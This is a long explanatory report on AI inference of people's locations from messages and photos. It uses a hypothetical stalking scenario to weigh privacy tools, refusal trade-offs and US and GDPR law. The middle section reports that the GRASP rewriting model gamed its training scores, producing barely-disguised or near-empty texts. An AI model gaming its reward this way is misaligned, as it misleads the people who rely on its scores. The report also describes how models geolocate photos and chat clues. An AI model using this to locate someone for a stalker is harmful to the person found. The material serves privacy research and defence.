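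Spyware can give a government access to private messages without seizing the phone, while the owner is still using it. Forensic Focus reports that Citizen Lab, Amnesty and the SHARE Foundation confirmed that Serbia had used two spyware programs, Pegasus and NoviSpy, against 15 targets. As in Russia, the reported misuse was the break-in itself. A language model could make stolen messages quicker to search, which is a concern for future cases but was not a finding in the Serbian one.

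Since August 2026, Cellebrite has sold the same kind of analysis to companies, offering Genesis for internal investigations, including ones into employee misconduct. If Priya's employer examined her work phone over a missing payment, the evidence could include everything her friends had written to her on it. The system logs every query, so the company could later discover that a manager had used it to look up where someone lived, but only if somebody read the log. Lena would have no right to see the log merely because her name was in the chat, though data protection law might give her one, depending on the country.

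### Home addresses from chatbots

A chatbot might give out a private person's home address without reading anybody's messages, since it could find the address on the web in a public directory, a company register or an old news story. Anyone assessing a report of such an incident would need to know whether the address was correct, whether it was already easy to find, and what the user had typed in. The user's input matters because working out an address from scattered remarks in a chat history gives a stalker something a directory could not, while copying a listed address for a name he supplied only saves him a search.

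The first kind of incident is also much easier to document, because a journalist can ask a chatbot for volunteers' addresses and check whether the answers are correct. To document the second kind, the journalist would need the messages, the chatbot's answer and evidence that the person who asked had acted on it.

### Why partner abuse would rarely appear in reports

None of the cases above involves a jealous partner who used a model to search someone's private messages. Such cases would seldom come to light, even if they were common.

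Suppose Lena's former partner picked up Daniel's unlocked phone, asked the assistant where she was and then turned up in Whitby. Lena would not know how he had found her. He might have followed her, guessed that she would be at her mother's or asked a mutual friend. Daniel might not know that anyone had touched his phone. If Lena went to the police, they would probably record the stalking but might never ask whether he had used an assistant, in which case the crime would appear in the statistics without any mention of AI.

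Someone who only wanted to monitor a person would be even harder to detect. A controlling partner could check every week whether Lena's account of her movements matched what her friends had written, without ever revealing what he knew. Victims may also have good reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of retaliation or shared children. Chen and colleagues found people snooping on shared chatbot accounts, which is the closest documented behaviour, but those people did not need a model's help to read the histories.

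The company that runs the assistant might have a record of the question. But "Where's Lena this week?" is an ordinary thing for Daniel to ask about a friend, and the record would look the same if her former partner had typed it.

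## How well technical safeguards work

Software could protect Lena's whereabouts before Daniel sends a message, before a copy reaches an AI company, on the phones that store it, and in the model that someone asks about it. Researchers have built tools for most of these points, usually to protect a message's writer from a company. Lena is harder to protect because she did not write the messages and the person looking for her may know her well.

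### Warnings before sending

A warning tool runs on the user's own device and points out what a draft message reveals. University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes what it calls a preliminary study towards such a tool for chatbot users. In that study, *Automated Annotation of Privacy Information in User Interactions with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label about 250,000 messages in English and Chinese. GPT-4o decided whether each message revealed anything private about the user, picked out the revealing phrases and stated what each one disclosed. People checked 400 of the messages and agreed with 96% of its decisions about whether a message revealed anything private.

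Sending drafts to GPT-4o for checking would itself disclose them, so the researchers used GPT-4o's answers to train models small enough to run on a personal device. The best of these correctly judged whether a message was revealing 84% of the time in English and 88% in Chinese. It was less accurate at identifying the revealing phrases. In English, it found about 71% of them, and about 40% of the phrases it flagged were false alarms that did not appear in GPT-4o's answers. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for items such as names and phone numbers, found only 14% of the revealing phrases.

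The tool might also leave details about Lena unflagged. It covers other people only if the text identifies them as the user's family, friends or close associates. In one of the researchers' examples, it does not flag "Shanghai is also where David works" because nothing shows that David is connected to the user. It might therefore flag "my friend Lena is at her mum's" but not a pasted message that says "Bean's at her mum's till Sunday."

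Zeng and colleagues also told GPT-4o to skip vague phrases, such as "go a place", and connections it would have to guess at. These rules reduce false alarms, but they also exclude many of the clues in a private chat. For example, "Usual place, 7" looks vague to anyone who has not read the earlier messages that identify the place.

To work, a warning also has to change what people write. Wang and colleagues told participants what a model could infer from four short comments and asked how concerned they would be about including each one in a chatbot conversation. Of the participants, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four, and 28% were not at all concerned about any. The comments were invented, so people might care more about their own. A warning would be of little use to Daniel, because he wrote to Maya to tell her where Lena was.

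### Rewriting with an attacker and an editor

A tool can rewrite the text instead of only warning the user. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a model first acts as an attacker, guessing facts about the writer and explaining which clues it used. The model then acts as an editor and removes those clues or makes them vaguer. The two steps repeat until the attacker can no longer guess or the tool reaches a set number of rounds.

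The attacker can identify location clues that a redaction tool misses because they contain no place name. For example, a Reddit user mentioned walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. This was a dance performance at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the reference to the shark reveals where the writer lived.

The researchers tested the method on 426 real Reddit profiles. Across eight kinds of fact, GPT-4 guessed 86.7% correctly from the original text and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had redacted it. When the method rewrote the text instead, GPT-4 guessed 45.3% correctly after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Five rounds of rewriting without access to the attacker's guesses protected people less than two rounds with access.

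Rewriting hid cities much better than countries, and the result for cities matters more to someone who fears a stalker. When the correct answer was a city, GPT-4 guessed it 24.6% of the time after redaction, but only 6.8% after one round of rewriting and 1.3% after three. When the answer was a country, it was right 59.2% of the time after redaction and 46.1% after three rounds of rewriting. References to a city tend to be more specific, which makes them easier to find and remove.

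The rewritten text was also more usable than the redacted text. Fifty people rated samples of both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rewritten samples scored 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, compared with 0.47 for the redacted ones. But the score for meaning fell with more rounds of rewriting, from 0.79 after the first to 0.67 after the third.

Using GPT-4 as the editor means sending it the private text. To avoid this, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B that can run on the user's own computer. It acts as editor, attacker and judge of whether the edited text keeps its meaning. During training, the model wrote eight versions of each text and learned from the ones that scored best.

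The rewriting model also learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. When the researchers penalised the model only if the attacker guessed correctly, it disguised clues just well enough to fool that attacker, and a stronger one could still recover them. With no limit on length, it produced nearly empty texts that revealed nothing. The final version penalises the model if the attacker makes any confident guess, right or wrong, and rejects rewrites less than half or more than twice as long as the original.

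The table compares GRASP with redaction, rewriting by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and SEAL, an earlier on-device system it builds on. The texts were invented online comments. In the "hard" ones, the clues were in the context rather than in explicit identifiers. Another model, GLM-5, tried to guess each writer's location and scored how much of the meaning remained. For SEAL and GRASP, the figures come from the round with the best overall balance of privacy and usefulness.

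| Version of the text | Location guessed, main set | Location guessed, hard set | Meaning kept, hard set (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 89.1% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft redaction | 36.2% | 79.6% | 0.90 |
| Rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 21.9% | 0.72 |
| Rewritten by SEAL | 1.5% | 20.3% | 0.57 |
| Rewritten by GRASP | 5.0% | 21.2% | 0.48 |

All three rewriting systems worked far better than redaction, but each still left about one in five locations in the hard comments guessable. GRASP's advantage over SEAL came from hiding other facts, such as education and gender. For location alone, GRASP did slightly worse and kept less of the meaning. Gemini hid locations about as well as the two local systems and changed the text less, but users have to trust Google with the original text.

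Local rewriting is also slow. A full round, including the attacker's guesses, took GRASP 13.8 seconds, so five rounds would take more than a minute. That might be acceptable for a long post, but few people would wait that long to send a text message. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) adds that such repeated rewriting can make a text useless when a small local model does the editing.

According to *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), most rewriting methods also don't account for why someone included a detail, so they remove details the text needs. Rewriting therefore suits public posts and questions to chatbots, where the writer's location is usually incidental, much better than private messages like Daniel's, whose purpose is to communicate a place.

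In both sets of tests, the attacker had only the text. Staab and colleagues warn that a reader with background knowledge might still succeed, and Lena's former partner has a lot of that knowledge. He could also use the tool himself. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh point out that an attacker could misuse a model trained to find revealing clues, although stronger models are already available to anyone.

### Photos sent in chats

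Senders can edit photos in the same way, by changing the details that reveal a place. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures the risk with GeoTrace, which has a model list the clues in a photo and then narrow down the location from region to street. On 525 ordinary outdoor photos without famous landmarks, Gemini 3 Flash came within a kilometre 25.7% of the time, at a cost of about 17 cents per photo. The paper's defence, GeoShift, cut that rate to 3.8% by altering a few small clues so that they suggest a similar-looking place elsewhere. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also edits small clues, such as a floor sign in Khmer script that placed one photo in Cambodia. Across a range of models and methods, it reduced the share of photos placed in the right city from 41.2% to 9.9%, and people rated the quality of the edited photos 4.43 out of 5. But protecting a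 photo took a median of 8.3 minutes and cost 32 cents, and the user has to tell the system where they took it. If the system runs on a commercial model, the provider receives both the photo and its true location. The attackers in these tests also had no captions or messages. Someone reading a chat would have both, so editing the harbour out of a photo of Lena would achieve little if Daniel's caption named Whitby.

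### Replacing names and places before text reaches a provider

Someone who wants a chatbot's advice about a friend can replace the friend's name with a false one. *Whistledown*, by McMurray and Tirmazi (2025), describes a tool that does this automatically. Their company, Dorcha, built it after users of its assistant said they had been making up names themselves.

Whistledown replaces names, cities and organisations before the text leaves the device, then puts the real names back into the chatbot's answer. It checks each word against a compact list of names, and a small model decides whether a possible match is a name in that sentence. "So" is a Korean name, for example, but not in "So I fell down the hill." The tool uses the same replacements throughout a conversation so that the chatbot can follow who did what. In one example, a woman goes to Dallas with her husband and comes back alone,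 saying that he had business in Chicago, but the user saw him in Miami with someone else. The chatbot receives the same story set in Cairo, Amman and London. The next conversation gets new replacements, which makes it harder for the provider to connect the two.

Whistledown replaces names whether or not the person has a clear connection to the user, so it protects people in Lena's position better than the warning tool does.

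Replacements can still hint at the original details. In one mode, Whistledown converts a name into numbers, adds random noise to them and picks the closest match from its own list of names. A higher value of the setting ε (epsilon) means less noise and less privacy. At ε = 1, "Ibrahim" became "Cooper", but at ε = 400 it became "Yusuf", which could suggest the same ethnic background.

On a MacBook Air with 8 GB of memory, the tool added about 0.3 seconds for a 12-word sentence full of names and 1.3 seconds for one of 59 words. Most people would tolerate that delay. A more serious problem is that the chatbot may answer about the wrong places. If Maya asked how long the journey from Whitby to York takes, the chatbot would receive the names of two other towns and work out the journey time between them.

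McMurray and Tirmazi say one of the tool's most fundamental limitations is that readers can still infer who someone is from the rest of the text. If a user complains about a colleague and a missed deadline, someone who knows the workplace may recognise the colleague under any name. Replacing Lena's name in a question would leave in the stitches, the mother's flat beside the harbour and the missed quiz, much as the filtered ChatGPT histories still contained clues to people's countries. An AI company might learn little from these details, but anyone who knew Lena and obtained the text could recognise her. Because the tool uses the same invented name for her throughout, whoever identified her would also learn everything else the conversation contained about her.

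### Processing on the device or in sealed hardware

If Maya's assistant runs entirely on her phone, no company receives Daniel's message and she doesn't need false names. But a phone can run only a fairly small model. McMurray and Tirmazi say that people who avoid cloud services must accept worse answers or pay for much more computing power.

Local processing also removes a possible check on misuse, because no provider can refuse or record a suspicious question. It would keep Lena's whereabouts from an AI company, but it would also let her former partner search for them without the company knowing.

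Running a language model on sealed server hardware is a compromise between running it on a phone and using an ordinary cloud service. The model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor designed so that even the company operating the server cannot read the data inside. Before sending anything, the user's device can request cryptographic proof of which program the hardware is running. The user gets the power of a server without relying only on the operator's promise not to look, but still has to trust the hardware maker and whoever checked the program.

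A trusted execution environment, which is a sealed area of hardware, protects text only while the text is inside it. Dorcha runs a gateway for individual users in such an environment, but the gateway forwards their altered questions to outside AI companies, which can read any text that Whistledown did not replace. To keep the whole exchange private, a service would have to run the language model itself inside the sealed hardware.

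Sealed hardware, like processing on the device, offers no protection from someone who is holding Daniel's unlocked phone.

### Permissions and access logs

Phone apps usually need the user's permission to read contacts, photos or location. Android does not make developers explain why they want the data, according to Radway and colleagues. Apple does, but it sets few requirements for the explanation, and developers tend to describe only the benefits.

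After their study with the PRIVA-SEE app, Radway and colleagues proposed that phones show users the likely consequences of granting an app's request for data. A request for location could warn that the app will probably be able to work out where the user lives and works, and a request for messages could warn that the app might be able to learn where the user's friends are. They also suggested letting people preview possible inferences before they agree, and using a model on the phone to scan new data and flag sensitive items, such as a photo of a medical bill.

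Another proposal is more detailed logs. Apple's App Privacy Report records that an app accessed the photo library, but not which photos it accessed. Radway and colleagues want a record of each item. If phones kept such a log for messages, Daniel could find out that his assistant had opened the March message about Whitby while he was asleep. Few other safeguards would let him discover that someone had used his phone to look for Lena. But the log would help only if he read it and the intruder couldn't delete the entry.

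The researchers did not test any of these changes. Their participants became less willing to share data after seeing inferences about themselves. A standard sentence in a permission request is much less striking, and people might soon learn to tap past it.

A phone also cannot check what happens to data after an app sends it elsewhere. Google requires developers in its app store to declare how they use and share data, but says it cannot determine this on their behalf. Even if the request is clear, Daniel is the one who answers it. A notice that his friends' locations are at risk may lead him to consider Lena's interests, but it does not give her a choice.

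### Adding noise to coordinates

A phone can also give apps a deliberately inexact position. *Geo-indistinguishability* is a mathematical standard for how much an inexact position may reveal. Suppose that Lena could be at either of two places, x and x′, and that her phone reports the point z. The method meets the standard if, for every choice of x, x′ and z,

P(z if Lena is at x) ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × P(z if Lena is at x′)

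Here P is the probability (or probability density) of reporting z, d(x, x′) is the distance between the two places, and ε sets the level of privacy, where smaller values are more private. The formula limits how strongly a report can indicate one place over the other, and this limit loosens as the distance between them grows.

One way to meet the standard is to add planar Laplace noise, which moves the point in a random direction by a random distance that averages 2/ε. At ε = 0.01 per metre, the reported point is 200 metres from the true one on average, and more than 500 metres away about 4% of the time.

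With this setting, if two homes are 100 metres apart, any reported location is at most e¹ (about 2.7) times as likely to come from one as from the other. After one report, someone who had thought both homes equally likely could be at most 73% sure which one Lena was in. For places a kilometre apart, the ratio can reach e¹⁰ (about 22,000), so the noise hides which house Lena is in but not which town.

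Adding about 200 metres of random noise to a phone's reported location barely affects some apps. A weather forecast would be the same, though a taxi might go to the wrong street. The protection weakens when a phone reports from the same place repeatedly. If it reported its position from the same bed on 100 nights, with fresh noise each time, the average of those points would typically be only about 20 metres from the bed. A phone can avoid this by reusing one noisy point for its owner's home.

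As Shi and colleagues point out, methods of this kind alter the location data that someone releases and do nothing about clues in a photo. They also miss clues in text, since a message like "She's at her mum's till Sunday" contains no coordinates to alter. Even if Lena's phone reported a point in the sea off Whitby, a reader who knew about the flat would still know where to find her. A tool could reword Daniel's message to suggest another house, but the message would then be false.

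### Limits on export and AI features in messaging apps

Some messaging apps, including WhatsApp, let people in a chat block others from exporting it or using its messages in the app's AI features. With this protection on, a jealous partner could not quickly copy years of messages into another model. The partner could still take screenshots or photograph the screen, and a model can read the images. This would take much longer, which might stop an impulsive search but not a determined one.

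An app's settings also apply only to that app, so they may not stop a separate assistant from reading its messages through notifications or the screen. Muse could read Signal messages this way without connecting to Signal.

Automatic deletion could make more difference, because many inferences depend on old messages. If Daniel and Maya's messages disappeared after a month, the one about the flat in Whitby would be gone by July. A thief who stole the phone then would read "her mum's" without knowing where that was, although Lena's former partner would still know. Daniel would also lose messages he might have wanted to keep, and an assistant might already have saved the flat's location in its memory.

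### Refusing to locate people

The last software safeguard for Lena is the model itself, which could refuse to say where she is. But many people have good reasons to ask. Suppose Daniel has offered to collect Lena from the station and asks his assistant, "What time does Lena get in tomorrow, and where?" Her former partner could type the same question on Daniel's phone. The account, the messages and the correct answer would be the same, so nothing in the request would show which of them was asking.

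Even if a model could often tell stalkers from other users, most of the questions it refused would come from innocent people, because stalkers ask such a small share of questions about where someone is. Suppose, using invented figures, that stalkers ask 10 of every 100,000 such questions, and that a model refuses 90% of theirs and 1% of everyone else's. It would refuse nine questions from stalkers and about 1,000 from other people. Users annoyed by those refusals might switch to a less careful assistant.

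A request for a list of everywhere a friend has slept since March is easier to judge, because few people need one. A model could decline to compile it and still answer a question about tomorrow's train. However, a patient stalker could build the same list by asking about one day at a time. The model could also give vaguer answers, such as "She's back on Thursday", but someone picking her up needs to know which station to drive to.

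In a 2023 experiment on Reddit users, Staab and colleagues found that alignment, the training intended to make models behave acceptably, was ineffective at preventing inferences about people. The models they tested are now old. More recent assistants were better at following instructions to protect privacy, but their replies still contained revealing clues.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) combines rewriting a text with a second step that adjusts it so that a model declines to guess facts about its writer. On open models, this reduced correct guesses from around 50% to below 5%. According to the paper, the protection also held up across different models and when the attacker reworded the question. The second step does not work on closed models, so against those the method offers only the rewriting.

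Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler method on photos in *GEO-Detective*. They added a visible watermark prohibiting geolocation, and both ordinary models and an AI agent built to locate photos did not guess the location. An attacker could try cropping or painting over the watermark. The test also does not show whether a similar notice would work in a private chat, and Lena could not add one to a chat she isn't in.

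Whether a request is refused depends on which model the person uses. Wu and colleagues note that providers have to enforce such restrictions, and that an attacker can switch to a model without them. Refusals are therefore most useful against someone who acts on impulse with the assistant already on Daniel's phone. They offer little protection against someone who copies the messages and chooses their own software.

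An assistant could also answer the question and tell Lena that someone had asked. In Zhang and Yang's simulations, the strongest defence let an agent contact the person whose information was at stake. A notification would give Lena a chance to leave Whitby or call Daniel, which a silent refusal would not. But it would also tell her about every harmless question her friends asked, including those from someone planning her surprise party. Daniel might also not want his assistant to report his questions to anyone.

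## Laws and company rules on location profiling

American law now strongly protects the location records a phone produces, but it gives much less protection to a message in which one friend tells another where a third is staying. European data protection law covers both, but it mainly binds companies and public bodies and does little about a former partner who has someone else's phone.

### Carpenter and the mosaic theory

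The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and if the warrant describes what the police may search. The amendment sets no limits on police actions that don't count as searches. Since 1967, the main test for a search has been whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

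Two older rules left most location information unprotected. Drivers on public roads could expect no privacy, because anyone could watch them. Under the *third-party doctrine*, which comes from 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, people lost protection for information they had given to a company.

The first of these rules weakened in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a car. Five of the nine justices thought that long-term tracking invaded the driver's privacy even though every journey was on public roads. Their reasoning became known as the mosaic theory, the legal version of the argument about aggregation. Under this theory, courts judge the cumulative effect of the data that police collect, as the law firm Stevens & Lee explains in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*.

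In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to phone records. Police investigating a series of shop robberies had obtained records showing which masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and that police can use the records to trace anyone's past movements, even someone they did not suspect at the time. The court also declined to apply the third-party doctrine, because people can hardly take part in modern life without producing such records. It did not decide whether obtaining less than seven days of records would be a search.

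Inference was central to this reasoning. A George Washington Law Review commentary, also titled *Carpenter v. United States*, traces it to Justice Sotomayor's opinion in *Jones*. That opinion treated location data as sensitive because others can infer a person's family, political, religious and sexual associations from it.

### What Chatrie decided

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to short periods of location tracking in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, after apparently talking on a phone outside. Police obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone in a given area at a given time. Google first supplied records without names for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Police chose nine of them and received two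 hours of their movements, including outside the 150-metre radius. They then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining Chatrie's location records was a search. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), five justices agreed on the reasoning. The sixth, Justice Gorsuch, reached the same result by treating the records as an electronic diary that belonged to Chatrie.

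Google's records were more revealing than those in *Carpenter*. They placed a phone within about 20 metres, could show which floor of a building it was on, and typically contained 720 positions a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter's phone. The government argued that two hours of such records reveal little about a person's life. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that even one trip could be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer. It added that "whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds", since an officer cannot know in advance what the records will show.

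The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History. The court noted that Google had repeatedly pressed users to do so, without telling them in the prompt how often it would record their position. The court also held that people do not give up their rights "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

Stevens & Lee suggests that *Chatrie* may in practice end the mosaic theory. If two hours of phone records are enough for a search, courts no longer need to ask how much data must be combined before it counts as one. That helps anyone whose phone records the police want. It could hurt someone in Lena's position, because no single message in the group chat reveals much about her, and her objection would have to rest on what the messages reveal together.

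### What Chatrie left open

The justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled that the second and third steps were unlawful, because the police, not a judge, chose whose records to examine further. The records of three of the nine users showed trips to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. Another federal court has ruled that geofence warrants are never valid, and Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that *Chatrie* seems to leave that ruling intact.

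Chatrie himself may not benefit from the decision, because courts can admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant later found invalid. The decision may also stop few future geofence warrants to Google, because the company moved Location History from its servers to users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Other companies still hold similar records. The UNC School of Government gives the example of Starbucks, whose app collects customers' precise locations.

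In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) ask whether police will need a warrant to follow people with number plate readers, drones or facial recognition. The ruling also doesn't settle the limits on "reverse" searches, in which police ask a company to identify everyone who did a certain thing, such as looking up an address.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation case in which a suspect told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025, federal authorities obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had typed that question. Police could use a similar warrant to learn who had been using a chatbot to find Lena. This might help them catch a stalker,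 but it would also identify friends who had asked for innocent reasons.

Congress could regulate these practices, but the White House has done little to encourage it. In March 2026, the Trump administration published recommendations for national AI legislation, including a proposal to override state AI laws. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) notes that they never mention the Fourth Amendment.

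### Whether drawing an inference is a search

Since *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court has generally required American police to get a warrant before searching a seized phone. Suppose police have seized Tom's phone in a burglary case and have a valid warrant to search it, and an officer asks an AI tool to list everywhere Lena has been since March. The Court has not decided whether a request like this is a further search.

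The best argument that inferring a location is not a search comes from *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which police had pointed a heat sensor at a house. The court held that the measurement was a search, but the majority agreed with the dissenters that an inference alone is not one. An officer who reads Tom's messages and works out that Lena is in Whitby has not obtained any new evidence. Software that reaches the same conclusion only does so faster, and judges could hardly supervise every conclusion an investigator draws.

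In *Kyllo* and *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that police can avoid the Fourth Amendment because they had to interpret the data before it revealed anything. In *Carpenter*, the Court also gave weight to how easily police could reconstruct someone's past. It thought people could reasonably expect privacy partly because following them used to be slow and expensive. Reading years of messages used to be slow and expensive too. But in both cases the police were obtaining new data, so neither decision directly addresses data they already hold.

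In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2026) offers a possible middle position: the size of a digital search should depend on what the software's settings expose to a human observer, directly or by implication, and not on how much data the software processes. He applies this to both geofence warrants and AI queries. On this view, a question about the burglary that returned three messages would be a small search, even if the software had read the whole phone. A question about Lena's movements would be a much larger search. A court could use this argument here only if it accepted that the officer's question needs its own justification, even though the warrant already covers the phone.

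A lawyer could also argue that an inference exceeds the warrant, without claiming that inference is itself a search. A warrant must describe its target so that police do not search indiscriminately, and a warrant for evidence of a burglary gives them no obvious reason to reconstruct the life of the suspect's friend. Some forensic tools can restrict searches to what a warrant allows. However, police can often use evidence of another crime that they find while keeping within the warrant, and a broadly worded warrant may permit almost any question about the messages.

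Some judges have suggested that AI could change their view of which surveillance is lawful. The Congressional Research Service quotes a federal appeals court that allowed footage from a camera on a pole, but saw further concerns if police combined such cameras with AI "to build a far more comprehensive portrait of an individual's life." Federal courts have also mostly allowed number plate databases. One judge wrote that such surveillance could become too intrusive at some point, and asked when that would be.

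Even if the officer's question were a search, Lena probably could not challenge it, although Tom could. American courts treat Fourth Amendment rights as personal, so a defendant usually cannot exclude evidence that police found by unlawfully searching someone else's phone.

*Chatrie* does not help Lena much either. According to Laperruque and Ringrose, the test is whether the data are highly sensitive and whether people shared them because they wanted the other party to use them. Unlike Google's users, who did not share their movements for Google's staff to read, Lena told Daniel where she was because she wanted him to know.

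Judges can assess an inference only if the police tell them about it. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of a book by Kerr, describes how a Louisiana detective applied for a warrant to arrest a man named Reid. The detective cited only "a credible source" and left out that he had used facial recognition. The judge signed the warrant, and Reid spent six days in a Georgia jail before police realised they had the wrong man. A detective could describe a model's guess about someone's whereabouts in the same way, and the judge would have no reason to ask whether the model had confused two places called Richmond.

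### Messages held by companies and data for sale

Police can also seek messages from the company that stores them. The Stored Communications Act restricts what email, phone and social media companies may disclose. Police need anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the kind of information, according to the Congressional Research Service. The act's text lets them obtain some older messages without a warrant, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment protects the content of emails, and police now normally get a warrant for it. *Chatrie* supports that ruling, because the court in that case compared location history to emails and documents that users reasonably see as their own.

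The legal protection for messages pasted into a chatbot is less clear. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether people can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. *Chatrie*, decided the following month, makes protection more likely because people now ordinarily use chatbots on their phones. That protection would belong to the user, not to the friend whose messages they pasted.

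Police can sometimes avoid these rules by buying location data. *Chatrie* concerned data that the government had compelled a company to hand over, and according to Just Security, the decision gives no guidance on purchases. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that paying for the records should make no difference, because either way the phone's owner has not agreed to share them with the government. They expect agencies to keep resisting this view. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, claims that the Fourth Amendment does not apply to purchased location data labelled with a phone's advertising identifier instead of its number. Laperruque and Ringrose call this argument spurious because buyers can often work out whose phone it is.

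They also think courts will be slow to resolve the question, because agencies keep such purchases secret and few people learn that they have grounds to sue. They would prefer Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act.

A location profile inferred from messages would be harder to classify than a list of coordinates. A messaging company generally may not sell the text of its users' private messages, but an app that had read them through a phone's notifications might sell only what it inferred from them. Tanner (2026), in *From Data to Decisions*, proposes that courts treat it as a search when the government acquires a model's outputs, even through a private company. That would cover a purchased profile listing Whitby as a place where Lena often stays.

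### An inferred home address under the GDPR

The main European rules for companies are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Lena lives in York, so the UK's version would apply to her. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, with much the same definitions.

Suppose Maya's assistant works out from old messages that Lena lives in the flat above a certain bakery, and the company behind the assistant stores the address on its servers. Lena has never used the assistant, and nobody typed her address.

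The address is almost certainly personal data. The GDPR covers any information relating to a person whom someone could identify, directly or indirectly, and lists location data as an example. Information can be personal data even if it comes from someone else or is an opinion. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. A wrong address also counts, because the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. The GDPR sets no minimum precision, so "up north for a bit" is covered if it is clearly about Lena.

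A home address isn't in the GDPR's list of especially sensitive data, which includes health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. But the stricter rules for that data can cover an address if something on the list can be inferred from it. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that these rules applied to publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could indirectly reveal sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the rules apply even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. British courts can consider these rulings but don't have to follow them.

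If the assistant noted that Lena was at her mother's until her stitches came out, the note would therefore probably be health data. The company would need explicit consent from Lena, with whom it has never been in contact, or one of a few other legal grounds. A strict reading of this rule would make many ordinary assistants unlawful, because people often mention their friends' illnesses. A looser reading would protect only facts that a company deliberately looks for, but that is hard to reconcile with the 2023 ruling.

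The GDPR exempts the "purely personal or household" activities of individuals such as Maya, and its introductory text gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples. She can keep Lena's address, and Daniel can tell her about the stitches, without either of them becoming subject to data protection law. Under the same text, companies that provide the means for such activities remain covered, including the one that stores Maya's assistant's notes.

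The *household exemption* may also benefit Lena's former partner, but the Court of Justice has interpreted it narrowly. In 2003, the court refused to apply it to a Swedish woman who had posted information about her colleagues on a public website. In 2014, it refused again in the case of a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. If Lena's former partner posted her address online, he would lose the exemption. If he only looked it up and told nobody, he could argue that the search was purely personal, even if it frightened her.

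The company should normally tell Lena that it has obtained data about her from someone else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. She also has the right to get a copy of the data, have mistakes corrected and, in many circumstances, have the data deleted, but in practice she would first have to suspect that the company had any.

The company would then have to find Lena in other people's accounts, where she may appear as "Bean" or "her". To search properly, it would have to work out which messages are about her, which is the same processing that created the risk. The GDPR does not require a company to collect extra information merely to identify someone, so the company might reply that it can't tell which notes concern her. It would also have to protect Maya's privacy when deciding what to show Lena.

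### Precise geolocation in American states

The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, but many states have passed their own. These laws often give special protection to *precise geolocation*, meaning data that place a person within a small radius set by the statute.

California's radius is 1,850 feet (564 metres), while Virginia and several other states use 1,750 feet. A circle with California's radius covers almost exactly one square kilometre, so the law may still cover a phone's position after it has been blurred. With random noise that averages 200 metres, about 98% of the reported points would still be within 1,850 feet of the phone.

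How a company obtains a location can matter more than the distance. California's definition covers data "derived from a device" that a company uses, or intends to use, to locate someone within the radius. A phone's GPS position clearly meets this definition, but it is doubtful that an address a model inferred from messages does. A lawyer could argue that the address was derived from a device because the messages came from a phone, but the definition seems to have been written for data from signals and sensors.

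Virginia's definition covers information "derived from technology" that directly identifies a person's specific location, but it excludes the content of communications. A company could rely on that exclusion for anything it learned by reading messages. Someone in Lena's position could answer that her address was inferred from the content and is not itself content, but she would then have trouble showing that it directly identifies her location.

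The table applies these definitions to three findings, supposing that Lena lived in the state concerned.

| What the company holds | GDPR personal data | Precise geolocation in California | Precise geolocation in Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her phone's GPS position at the flat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The flat's address, inferred from messages | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |
| "She's in Whitby this week" | Yes | No, the area is too large | No, the area is too large |

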